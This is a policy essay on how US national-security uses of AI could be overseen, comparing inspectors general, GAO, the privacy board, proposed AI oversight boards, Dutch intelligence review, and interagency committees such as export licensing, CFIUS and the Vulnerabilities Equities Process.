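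Delay is a more practical worry. Under S. 5616, a first review could take 90 days, a second another 90 and an appeal to the Commerce Secretary 90 more, or about nine months in total. The military wants new models in service within 30 days of release. Rasser replies that his 30-day review would mostly run alongside tests that developers already do, and that a predictable month's delay does less harm than another sudden shutdown. That works for model releases, but a change in how the military uses a model often has no launch date, so the panel would need its own way to learn of it early.

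Several layers of review can also produce less scrutiny than one. The Special Competitive Studies Project's memo warns that a regulator who receives a case after another office has examined it may rubber-stamp that office's work. In a military case, the Defense Department would presumably be the first to examine it, because it has the data.

Secrecy adds to that danger. An FTC lawyer without the right clearance could not see the target list or the intelligence behind it, and would have to rely on the Defense Department's summary. Rasser would solve this by borrowing cleared staff from the NSA and the national laboratories for his agency and giving it classified computers. Borrowed staff know the systems well, but some would return to the agencies whose requests they had just reviewed.

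Jurisdiction is harder to fix. The 2023 memo notes that executive and independent agencies cannot compel each other, so any cooperation would have to be voluntary. A White House office could bring them together, but it couldn't regulate directly or require an independent commission to follow its guidance. Congress would have to pass a statute to make the FTC's view binding on the Defense Department.

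The departments are also not fully separate. After the June shutdown, the Brennan Center noted questions about whether Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon had influenced Commerce's decision. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect that personal animosity played a part, though his argument does not depend on it. There is no public proof that it did. But Lutnick and Hegseth serve the same President, and a company that had just fallen out with one of them could hardly be confident that the other would consider its case impartially.

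## The view that independent bodies should check from outside

The officials on a panel of several departments would still all serve the same President. Civil liberties groups, including the Brennan Center and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), therefore want an independent reviewer to examine how agencies use AI. The reviewer would need a security clearance, a legal right to the files and a job that did not depend on pleasing the agency.

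They worry most about people who never learn that software has singled them out. Toh and Ayoub give the example of SKYNET, an American intelligence programme that used AI to search Pakistani phone data for terrorism suspects. It flagged a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda because he regularly travelled for work to regions with known terrorist activity, and the government put him on a watch list. In Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) note that the 2024 rules for civilian agencies gave people notice of some AI-assisted decisions and a chance to challenge them, but national security systems were exempt.

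Agencies have their own civil liberties offices, but Patel and Toomey argue that agency leaders can sideline them. The White House's NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance, and an internal critic would have to fault these same people's programmes. CDT (2025) adds that the secrecy some uses need can also hide misuse. The argument holds even if everyone acts in good faith, because a commander who has built a campaign around Maven is not the best judge of whether it works.

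### Who can look now

| Overseer | What it can demand | What it can publish | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department inspector general | Department records, and contractors' documents by subpoena | Unclassified reports, and little more than titles for classified ones | Active, after the President dismissed the previous one in 2025 |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Agency records, with weaker rights over intelligence files | Most of its audits | Active, but cannot enforce its recommendations |
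| Armed services and intelligence committees | Testimony and documents, by subpoena if necessary | Hearings and reports, within classification rules | Still without the Minab findings in the summer |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified documents and interviews about counterterrorism | Reports, after officials remove secrets | One member out of five in April |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Information supporting requests for surveillance | Redacted versions of important opinions | Active, with no authority over air strikes |

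An inspector general works inside a department but also reports to Congress. Inspectors general can subpoena contractors, which matters for commercial AI because Palantir or a cloud host may hold part of the record. But the law lets the defense secretary stop an audit that touches on operational plans or intelligence, provided Congress is told.

Dismissal is a bigger threat. In January 2025 President Trump fired the department's inspector general, Robert Storch, along with more than a dozen others. A federal judge ruled that September that the firings were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Whatever the motive for the firings, Storch's successors know they could be fired too. Liberal Currents' *Guardrails for Democracy* calls the dismissals retaliatory and argues for stronger statutory protection.

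### What the auditors found

The inspector general's office has already evaluated how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency integrated Maven, finishing on 10 February 2026, 18 days before the strike on the school in Minab. The agency analyses satellite imagery and took over Maven's imagery work in 2023. Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (2026) is classified, but its public entry shows that the inspectors made one recommendation, which is also classified and still open.

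That recommendation might concern outdated imagery, staffing or paperwork. Nobody without access can tell, so it would be wrong to treat it as a missed warning about Minab. The evaluation shows that inspectors can gain access to a targeting system. But if the agency ignores their advice, voters cannot find out what that advice was.

DoD OIG's earlier *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024) covered the department's central AI office, including its work on strategy and policy and how it bought and developed AI products. It found that the office was overdue on some of this work. DoD OIG (2026) then opened a follow-up on its AI recommendations.

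The inspectors also audited Advana, a platform that collects data from 437 of the department's systems. According to MeriTalk, they found that the AI office had not put in place several required controls on the connections between Advana and those systems. The audit covered data security rather than AI models, but models depend on the data that comes through such connections.

GAO is more independent of the President. He nominates its head for a single 15-year term, but only Congress can remove that person. GAO also publishes more detail. In its October 2026 audit, for example, it reported that some project managers did not know whether anyone would monitor their AI. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which GAO published in April, reviewed 13 AI purchases at the Defense Department and three civilian agencies. It recommended that each agency systematically collect lessons from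 its purchases so that others could use them, and all four agencies agreed.

Agencies do not always carry out recommendations they have agreed with. In May 2025 GAO had 79 priority recommendations outstanding for the Defense Department, on subjects including readiness and fraud. About a year later the department had carried out 17 of them, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). In 2023 GAO also made 35 recommendations on AI to 19 federal agencies, which had implemented four by July 2025. When GAO reviewed federal AI requirements in 2025, two White House offices declined to meet its auditors, although one of them sent written comments.

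Unlike auditors, congressional committees can withhold money, but they often lack interest or expertise. Toh and Ayoub note that Congress abolished its own Office of Technology Assessment and now relies on industry experts who have a stake in the rules. They want a new science and technology hub for legislators, and a GAO review of how the Defense Department protects privacy and civil rights when it uses AI.

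On 26 February 2026, two days before the Minab strike, Common Cause (2026) and two other groups sent a letter asking the armed services, intelligence and oversight committees to summon Hegseth. They also wanted the department to report regularly on which AI capabilities it had deployed in classified systems and under what usage policies. The letter wrongly claims that Directive 3000.09 requires "meaningful human control", which is stricter than the directive's wording. But the request for regular reports is a good one. A committee that already had a list of deployed systems could have asked about Maven on the day of the strike.

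### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the closest existing model for what CDT and the Brennan Center want. Congress gave the board its present form in 2007 to check that counterterrorism programmes respected people's rights. In 2014 it reported that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had contributed nothing meaningful to counterterrorism, and Congress outlawed the practice the next year. Its reports on Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, led officials to declassify hundreds of facts about how the programme worked.

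That is an impressive record for a tiny agency. The board's phone-records report helped the public judge the programme, but it came out only after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked the programme's existence in 2013.

It was never large enough to watch military AI. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, one of whom it identified as a technologist, and its budget that year was $12.3 million. Of its members, only the chair worked full time. By April 2024 it had published eight reports and four follow-ups. Its remit was also limited to counterterrorism, which would leave out many of the Defense Department's uses of AI.

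The board had begun to take an interest in AI and planned a public forum on AI in counterterrorism in 2024. The ACLU and Brennan Center wrote *Comment of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center* (2024) for that forum. In January 2025, President Trump fired the board's three Democratic members, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. The board needs three members for a quorum. Without a quorum, it cannot take on new projects, according to Just Security.

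A federal judge found two of the dismissals illegal in May 2025, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), but Williams was still the only member in April 2026. In remarks quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*, she pointed out that the board had lacked a quorum several times before and that its work continued. Slow appointments caused many of those earlier gaps, but this time the President had removed members who might have criticised his agencies.

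The board's staff still published reports, including one on facial recognition at airports in May 2025 and a largely favourable one on Section 702 in April 2026. In the second, they warned that the FBI's declining searches for Americans' information might mean that agents were hesitating and could miss threats. Figures published the same day showed that these searches had risen again, from 5,518 in 2024 to 7,413 in 2025, though they were still far below the 57,000 of 2023. The staff may be right about hesitation, but critics did not trust the report because the board had only one member, and so only one party was represented, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

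### Deeks's remedies

Ashley Deeks, who described national security AI as a double black box, would rather strengthen several existing checks than rely on one new body. Her main proposal borrows from the law on covert action, which requires the President to personally approve a secret operation and tell selected members of Congress, generally beforehand.

Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposed the following procedure:

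1. Congress defines high-risk AI tools as those that pose a significant risk of loss of life, or that could seriously damage foreign or military relations if they became known.
2. Before an agency uses one, the President signs an "AI Determination". It describes the tool, names the agencies that may use it, and concludes that the use is lawful, is necessary for national security and has benefits that outweigh its risks.
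3. The President notifies the relevant committees soon afterwards.
4. The committees continue to hear about significant failures and changes in use.

In 2026, according to Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks argued that people who disagree about what AI should be allowed to do can often still agree on a procedure. Hers calls for the President's signature, though she would accept a cabinet member's if the President's took too long to get. The procedure would also usefully require officials to assemble a written case, which lawyers from several agencies would probably review.

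The definition is unclear about whether it covers targeting support in Maven. Her examples include tools that use force autonomously, which would leave Maven out, but the broader criterion of a significant risk to life would seem to include it. A statute would have to say explicitly whether such support is covered, or government lawyers would choose the narrower reading.

Patel objects that this model does not suit a system that runs all day. That objection is less serious if the President approves a category of use and reports failures, as Deeks suggests, than if every output needs a notice. But Deeks's approach depends heavily on the agency recognising and admitting its own failures.

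Deeks's 2025 book also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI, a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, and an expert oversight board. The committee could have a permanent staff, which would help with the shortage of expertise. Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box* lists foreign allies, technology companies, journalists and whistleblowers among the checks she looks for beyond Washington. Allies have some leverage because American forces need their bases and intelligence. Patel doubted in 2025 that companies would restrain the government, since they were pressing it to adopt AI. Anthropic tried to restrain it a few months later, and the Defense Department replaced the company.

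### A new overseer

CDT has the most concrete proposal for a new institution. Laperruque (2024), in *Testimony of Jake Laperruque*, asked a House committee to create a bipartisan AI oversight board whose members and staff would hold clearances and have access to every national security use of AI. The board would check compliance with existing rules, advise Congress and the administration, and urge agencies to declassify documents.

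Laperruque did not want the public to depend entirely on the board. Under the proposal, agencies would also have to consider declassifying their impact assessments, legal analyses and tests of whether an AI system works. If heavy redactions made a document hard to understand, they would publish a summary. Each year they would report what types of AI they used, on what data and for what purposes, how many people it affected, and how often evidence from it reached a court.

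Patel and Toomey propose either expanding the privacy board or creating a new one. The board would have full-time members, some with expertise in machine learning, and would pay enough to hire engineers. Agencies would have to tell it about existing and proposed systems. It could examine training data, tests and models, and could subpoena companies through the attorney general. It could recommend that an agency stop using a system but could not order it to.

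Both proposals date from 2024 and would put the overseer inside the executive branch. CDT repeated its recommendation in March 2025, two months after the President had emptied the privacy board. Putting the overseer there now looks like a serious flaw, because a new board with ten times the staff would be just as easy to disable if the President could dismiss its members.

Congress could try to bar the President from dismissing the overseer except for misconduct, but the Supreme Court has become sceptical of such limits. It would be safer to put the overseer under Congress, like GAO, with cleared staff and an explicit right to see AI logs in intelligence files. The overseer could not give orders to the executive, but neither could Patel and Toomey's version, so little would be lost. The executive would resist opening its most secret files to another branch, and GAO's experience with the White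 House suggests the executive would sometimes not cooperate.

### The Dutch system

Dutch overseers have binding powers. Since 2018, the civilian and military intelligence services have needed approval from a minister and then from a three-member board, the TIB, to use their most intrusive methods, such as hacking and bulk interception. If the board refuses, the service may not proceed. A separate review committee, the CTIVD, checks operations while they run and afterwards, with direct access to the services' computers.

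In 2022 the review committee reported on automated analysis of the kind that worries American critics. Both services were using commercial tools to search open sources. The tools could reach huge amounts of personal data, some of it leaked, and the committee found that the law did not provide adequate safeguards. Because the law treated these searches as ordinary open-source research, the approval board had no say in them. Prior approval protects people only from the methods that legislators thought to list, so agencies in the Netherlands, as in the United States, can use bought or leaked data without it.

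Another case shows the value of binding powers. In 2020 the committee found that the services were unlawfully holding some bulk datasets, which covered millions of people, most of whom were of no interest to the services. Ministers disagreed and, because the finding was not binding, let the services keep the data. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, then complained to the committee's complaints division, whose decisions are binding. In 2022 the division ordered the services to delete five datasets.

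The services complained that prior approval was too slow against foreign hackers. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 moved some checks in such cases from the approval board to the review committee, which can halt an operation under way. The law also let the services appeal to a court. One member of the approval board, Bert Hubert, had resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan. Neither body reviews air strikes or other ordinary military operations. When a Dutch army unit gathered data on the public during the pandemic, a newspaper, NRC, exposed it.

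### Judges, small staffs and timing

American courts can also give binding orders, but they rarely do so in this field. Two journalists who sued, for example, needed evidence that only the government could have. Ahmad Zaidan, the SKYNET journalist, sued in 2017, claiming that the government had put him on a list of people to kill. A judge dismissed his claim the next year because he had not shown enough to suggest that he was on such a list. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American who said he had survived several air strikes in Syria, got further until the government invoked state secrets. An appeals court ended his case in 2021 because he had not plausibly shown that the United States was behind the attacks.

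The surveillance court does not have that problem, because the government must ask it for permission. Deeks expects its judges to ask what data an AI system was trained on and how often it is wrong. Patel is less sure they would, and suggests that Congress require agencies to provide this information. Under Section 702, the judges do not approve individual targets, of whom there were nearly 300,000 in 2024. But they periodically review the programme's rules, and could set conditions on the use of AI then. They cannot do this when an agency buys location data from a broker.

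Small staffs are less of a problem than the objection suggests, because an overseer can check a random sample. If reviewers picked 300 of the 13,000 strikes on Iran at random and found none in which the approving officer had relied on outdated imagery, they could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 percent. There could still have been as many as 130 such strikes, but the reviewers would know far more than anyone outside the military does now. A few dozen people with good access could review 300 strikes, so the logs matter more than the number of reviewers.

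Timing is a harder problem. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, relay a claim from Project Maven that it can now process 5,000 targets in a day. No outside body could approve targets at that pace, and few people would want it to try during a war, so it would have to examine the tool before the fighting starts. The Defense Department's operational test office, which oversees 268 weapons systems, could do part of this, but Hegseth halved its staff and ended its contractor support. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, goes further, arguing that Congress should have to approve advanced AI before the executive uses it in the functions most open to abuse.

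Even a late review can prevent harm if the same system stays in use. In the week after the Minab strike, when most of the campaign was still to come, an overseer with access to the logs could have checked how many other targets on the list were based on equally old imagery.

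## Do cross-agency committees restrain the agencies that sit on them?

The case for a joint panel on military AI rests on a prediction that departments with different interests will restrain one another. The US government has run committees on that theory for decades. An interagency system licenses exports. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process decides whether to tell a software company about a flaw in its product or keep the flaw secret for use in spying. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and the Federal Acquisition Security Council looks for suppliers that pose security risks.

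Cross-agency committees have restrained their members in routine cases, when a department needed the others' agreement and the others could see the file. They have been far less effective when the President wanted a particular result or when one department could legally act alone.

| | Export licensing | Vulnerabilities process | CFIUS | Acquisition council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Commerce, Defense, State and Energy | Ten, including Defense (with the NSA), the CIA, Homeland Security and Commerce | Nine, led by Treasury and including Defense, Commerce and the US Trade Representative | Seven, led by the White House budget office and including Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce |
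| **What starts a case** | A company's application | An agency's discovery of a flaw that is not publicly known | A filing by the buyer and seller, or the committee's own search | A referral from a member or another agency, or credible outside information |
| **Time limits** | 90 days in all | Five working days for agencies to respond | 45 days, then 45 more for an investigation and 15 for the President | 30 days for the supplier to reply |
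| **How it decides** | The chair rules first, and members vote on appeals | Consensus, or a majority vote | Consensus in practice | It recommends, and one of three officials issues the order |
| **Appeal** | Agencies can go up to the President | Agencies can go to the National Security Council | The President decides, and courts review only the procedure | The supplier can go to the D.C. Circuit |
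| **What the public sees** | Yearly totals | The number of flaws disclosed | Detailed yearly statistics | Orders, unless officials withhold them |

### How an export dispute reaches the President

A company that wants to ship a sensitive product abroad applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control bureau. BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications* lay out the route:

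1. BIS has nine days to approve the application, warn the company of a refusal, return it or refer it to the other departments.
2. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that wants a denial must cite the law and the regulation behind it. If it misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.
3. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee. Its chair hears their views and decides within 14 days.
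4. A department that dislikes the result has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority vote within 11 days. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign the appeal.
5. The loser has another five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, under the Commerce Secretary. This time the head of the department must sign. The board also votes, within 11 days.
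6. The head of a dissenting department then has five days to appeal to the President.

The limits add up to 90 days. The clock stops for certain delays, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant's answers or for a foreign government's assurances about the buyer. President Clinton set the timetable by executive order in 1995, and Congress wrote it into law in 2018, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*.

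Objecting gets harder at each step because it takes a more senior official. A licensing officer can routinely recommend a denial, but few cabinet secretaries will sign a letter objecting to one shipment of machine tools.

In Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the committee from 2015 to 2021, explains that the chair is a Commerce civil servant who is supposed to be neutral and apply the existing rules much as a judge would, and that political appointees vote at the next level, where the rules are unclear or reasonable people differ. If the appointees tie, the chair's original decision stands. Intelligence officials can attend both committees' meetings but have no vote.

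### What the licensing numbers show

The most recent full breakdown appears to be in BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023*, which lists 37,943 applications. BIS approved 85 percent, returned 13 percent without a decision and denied 2 percent. The Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases, or 1.6 percent of the total, and 45 of those went on to the Advisory Committee. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* lists about 30,500 applications for the calendar year, but its main text has no totals for approvals, denials or escalations.

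A 2 percent denial rate is a poor measure of restraint. Companies have little reason to apply for a licence they expect to be denied, and some applications that were returned rather than denied would probably have been refused. The departments also bargain over conditions, such as limits on who may use a machine, and the rate counts a licence with conditions the same as one without.

The 614 cases are hard to interpret for a different reason. Kim writes that in recent years the vast majority of the chair's decisions matched a unanimous recommendation from the departments, which is odd for a body that exists to settle disagreements. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) suggests an explanation. Officials in other departments told the auditors that they sometimes recommend denial just to start the dispute process, because BIS then has to share more information about the buyer. Some of the "disputes"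 are therefore requests for information, and the departments may well agree once they have it.

GAO found that BIS keeps its assessments of foreign buyers on a classified site that few people in the other departments can open. Energy Department officials did not always know that an assessment existed. A department that has not seen the evidence can make less use of its equal say in the decision.

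The same audit contains the clearest case of a department bypassing the committee it chairs. While looking up precedents for new applications, Defense Department officials happened to identify seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions already agreed by the Operating Committee. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of them. It said that three sets repeated promises the exporter had already made and that the other two did not fit the transaction. That may be true, and seven is a small number out of tens of thousands of licences, but BIS had not consulted the people who negotiated the conditions. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to do so in future.

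Some members of Congress think the chair has too much power. The House passed a bill in March 2024 that would have required the Operating Committee to vote on exports to China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes. Its sponsor, Rich McCormick, told the House that the chair had ignored everyone else's objections "60 percent of the time", according to the Congressional Record's *Review of Interagency Dispute Resolution Process* (2024). He had misread the figure, which Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for "Win-At-All-Costs" Approach* gives as the increase in decisions made without consensus between fiscal 2017 and 2019, not their share of the total.

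McCormick also gave a more useful figure, saying that in more than a tenth of cases the chair seemed to take a position that only one other committee member supported. His bill would have changed some of those outcomes, but it would have let the chair break ties, so Commerce would still have won whenever one of the other three departments supported it. A bill with the same title, H.R. 7962, cleared committee by 44 votes to none on 22 April 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

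Kim defends the existing arrangement. She writes that when she was chair, decisions went against the Defense Department only where the facts or the regulations did not support its recommendation. But she is judging her own work, and outsiders cannot check either side's account because companies learn the outcome of their cases but not the departments' arguments.

Politics probably matters more than the voting rule. BIS says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for sales to companies on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers, while BIS granted 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. The periods differ in length, and BIS is using the comparison to praise itself and criticise the previous administration. Still, the committees and appeal steps were the same, so a drop that large must be due in large part to what the people in charge wanted.

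### When the chair misses the deadline

A department that delays acting on an application loses its chance to object, but the regulation has no such penalty for BIS when BIS causes the delay.

That gap became important in 2025. Early in the new administration, managers told licensing officers to stop processing applications, and the pause lasted months, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), some companies said they had waited one to two years for a decision. Only 30 percent thought that BIS largely or moderately kept to its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47 percent for the other departments that review licences. The council represents exporters, who want faster decisions, but a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) similarly complains that BIS was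 reportedly holding routine applications indefinitely.

BIS replies in its annual report that it took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, well inside the limit and close to the 60 days of 2024. Critics compare the 62 days with 38 in 2023. Both comparisons are accurate, but the average covers only applications that BIS finished, so one that has been pending for 18 months does not raise it.

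In April 2026 two senior members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced a bill to make BIS decide within 90 days. The law already sets that limit, but the bill would add reporting duties and a GAO audit. The committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog* describes both.

The body running a panel on military AI could defeat the process by not sending cases to the other departments, which can't vote on cases they never receive.

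### Who decided on Nvidia's chips?

Advanced chips should be the kind of case that suits the committees, because they matter to both the economy and China's armed forces, and the departments disagree about them. After BIS rewrote its chip rules in October 2023, a senior official said that disputes with other departments had increased and were delaying licences (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving 'Many' Huawei Applications, Official Says*, 2024).

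In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump in July, and Nvidia soon announced that officials had assured it that licences would be granted. In August Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent of the revenue from the sales and settled for 15. Export law forbids the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application, so critics questioned whether the arrangement was legal.

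In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a more powerful chip, to approved customers in China in return for a 25 percent cut. A month later, BIS moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exporters who met conditions on security, testing and production, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*.

Under the regulations, a dispute starts with licensing officers and can be appealed as far as the President. Here the President announced the result first, and officials then worked out the terms. He has the power to do this because he is the final level of appeal. The departments' recommendations on these sales are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Defense Department objected. If it did, the objection had no visible effect on the policy.

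The bureau's 2025 report lists the H20 restriction among its achievements and does not mention the reversal. Congress has taken more interest. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would require licences for certain chips, despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

A law that Trump signed in August 2025 may help Congress see more of these decisions. BIS must now send two committees a yearly list of applications to sell to certain blacklisted buyers in countries such as China. The list must give the applicant, buyer, product, value and outcome, but it does not have to show how each department voted. It leaves out buyers who are not on the blacklists. The first list was due in August 2026, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025).

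### The June order on Anthropic's models

When Commerce restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the other departments did not formally review the decision. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, confirmed this at a House hearing in July and said the law did not require such a review.

Kessler can argue that the appeal route applies to licence applications, while Lutnick's letter only created the duty to apply for a licence. Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that BIS would normally hold for a new regulation. Export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so the order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

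The legal grounds make his position look weaker. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two, one of which is a power to impose interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. According to GAO, the section of the law containing this power requires a regular process, with Defense, Energy and State, to identify such technologies. Congress evidently expected several departments to help decide which technologies qualify, even if an interim control can come first.

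The second ground was a rule about military-intelligence users from a set of countries that includes Russia and China. The order itself covered foreign nationals from every country, so it applied to a British nurse asking Fable 5 about a spreadsheet. According to the Harvard Law Review, citing the rule was odd because the order was so broad and because the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

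Anthropic could in theory have brought in the other departments by applying for a licence. Commerce might even have lost, because disputes about emerging technologies are among the few that the Operating Committee can settle by vote. But a licence took 62 days on average. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

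Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way round Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had seen the technique find a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted at the time, so its account is missing.

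The restriction ended much as it had begun. According to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), Commerce lifted it after its own review of the security concerns. The country's most elaborate system for joint decisions on sensitive technology had no formal role the first time the government took a commercial AI model away from its users.

### Software flaws the government keeps

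Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in a widely used operating system. It can tell the manufacturer, which will fix it for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. If it keeps the flaw secret, criminals may find it too. In 2017 attackers used a leaked NSA tool called EternalBlue in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals and many other victims.

That November, the White House published a charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An agency that finds a flaw submits it with a proposal, and the other agencies have five working days to agree or object. If they can't settle it, a board of ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. A member that disagrees can appeal to the National Security Council. The board must review any flaw the government keeps secret every year.

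On the committee, Commerce can speak for software companies, Treasury for banks and Energy for the power grid, and the agencies that break into computers do not hold a majority. But the NSA, one of the agencies most likely to want to keep a software flaw secret, runs the secretariat, which circulates the cases and keeps the records.

Too few numbers have been published to show which agencies prevail. The first official count, for 2023, reported 39 disclosed flaws. The government did not publish how many it kept secret, so outsiders cannot calculate the disclosure rate. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but a single withheld flaw could matter more than all the disclosed ones if it were severe and present in every phone.

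Ten of the 39 flaws in the 2023 count came from earlier years, which is encouraging because it means officials first kept them secret and later changed their minds. Some may have lost their value to spies, but the yearly review still makes an agency justify its secret again. Without it, the manufacturers might still not know about those ten flaws.

The process has a serious gap because its charter allows for agreements with outside companies that restrict what the government may disclose. In 2016, under an earlier version of the process, the FBI paid a contractor to unlock an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. The bureau then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of the tool but not the technical details. Agencies that buy commercial AI could likewise be unable to give a committee technical details that their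 contracts don't provide.

### Foreign buyers of American companies

CFIUS gives outsiders a larger role than any of the other committees does. The foreign buyer and the American company in a deal file a notice with Treasury. The Director of National Intelligence assesses the threat but has no vote, so the official responsible for the intelligence doesn't bargain over the result. The committee can clear the deal, negotiate conditions or send it to the President, who alone can block it.

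Before the committee clears a deal, senior officials from Treasury and the agency leading the case must certify to Congress that no national security concern remains unresolved. One determined member can therefore hold up an approval. This strengthens the security agencies, but it also gives them a reason to negotiate, since a buyer will often accept conditions that address a specific concern.

In 2024 the committee received 116 short declarations and 209 full notices, and more than half of the notices went on to the second, investigative stage. Presidents have formally blocked only about a dozen deals since 1990. That figure understates the committee's influence, because buyers usually withdraw when they learn their deal will be blocked.

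The committee can also look for cases itself. It reviews thousands of unfiled deals a year, although it rarely contacts the companies, according to a JD Supra summary of its report for 2023. Export officials cannot easily do the same for exports when nobody has requested a licence.

The courts have given buyers a modest right to a fair hearing. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court could not review his judgment about national security, but it ruled in 2014 that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. Since then, agencies have known that a well-funded opponent may see part of their file.

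But the committee's careful procedure did not settle its most famous recent case, an offer by Japan's Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel. In December 2024 the members told President Biden that they could not agree. News reports suggested that the Trade Representative's office was the main opponent, while Defense, State and Treasury saw little danger. Biden, who had publicly opposed the deal for months, blocked it in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review and approved the purchase in June, with conditions that included a special share giving the government a say in the company.

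In this case, a trade regulator used its equal seat on the committee, and two Presidents reached opposite decisions on much the same facts within six months. If the news reports are right, the department that knew most about military needs was on the losing side the first time, and steelworkers' votes in Pennsylvania may have mattered more than its analysis.

### One supplier order in nearly seven years

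Congress created the Federal Acquisition Security Council in December 2018 to stop agencies from buying technology that an adversary could exploit. Its members share information and recommend that the government exclude a supplier or remove its products. The supplier gets notice, the reasons as far as security allows, and 30 days to reply. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides whether to issue an order for civilian systems, the Secretary of Defense for most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the most sensitive intelligence systems. The supplier can challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit.

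The first public order came in September 2025, when the intelligence director excluded products from Acronis, a Swiss backup and security company. Slow rule-making partly explains the long wait, since the contract clauses needed to enforce orders took effect only in December 2023. The council may also have usefully shared warnings in private. But one order is not enough to show whether its members restrain one another.

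The same statute offers a much quicker route under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which lets the head of one agency exclude a supplier from that agency's sensitive purchases without any other department's agreement. Two of the agency's senior officials must recommend the exclusion, and the agency head must find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and notify Congress. The supplier should normally have 30 days to respond first, but the agency head can act sooner if national security makes the matter urgent.

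Hegseth used this power against Anthropic, signing the designation a day after the risk memo. Commerce, which tests the company's models, and the Justice Department, which later had to defend the designation in court, both have seats on the council. Neither had a vote on the designation, because Hegseth could make it without the council.

An agency that can act by signing a document will usually do that rather than try to persuade six other agencies. Congress may have had good reasons for the emergency route, since a compromised router would need to be dealt with before the next quarterly meeting. Congress could still have required the council to confirm the decision within a few weeks.

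### Where the restraint came from

Votes mattered most when the status quo was the cautious option, as on the committee that runs the Entity List, which consists of Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes Treasury. Adding a company takes a majority, and the members must vote within 30 days unless all of them agree to wait, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. Removing a company takes a unanimous vote, so Commerce cannot take a Chinese firm it favours off the list if Defense objects.

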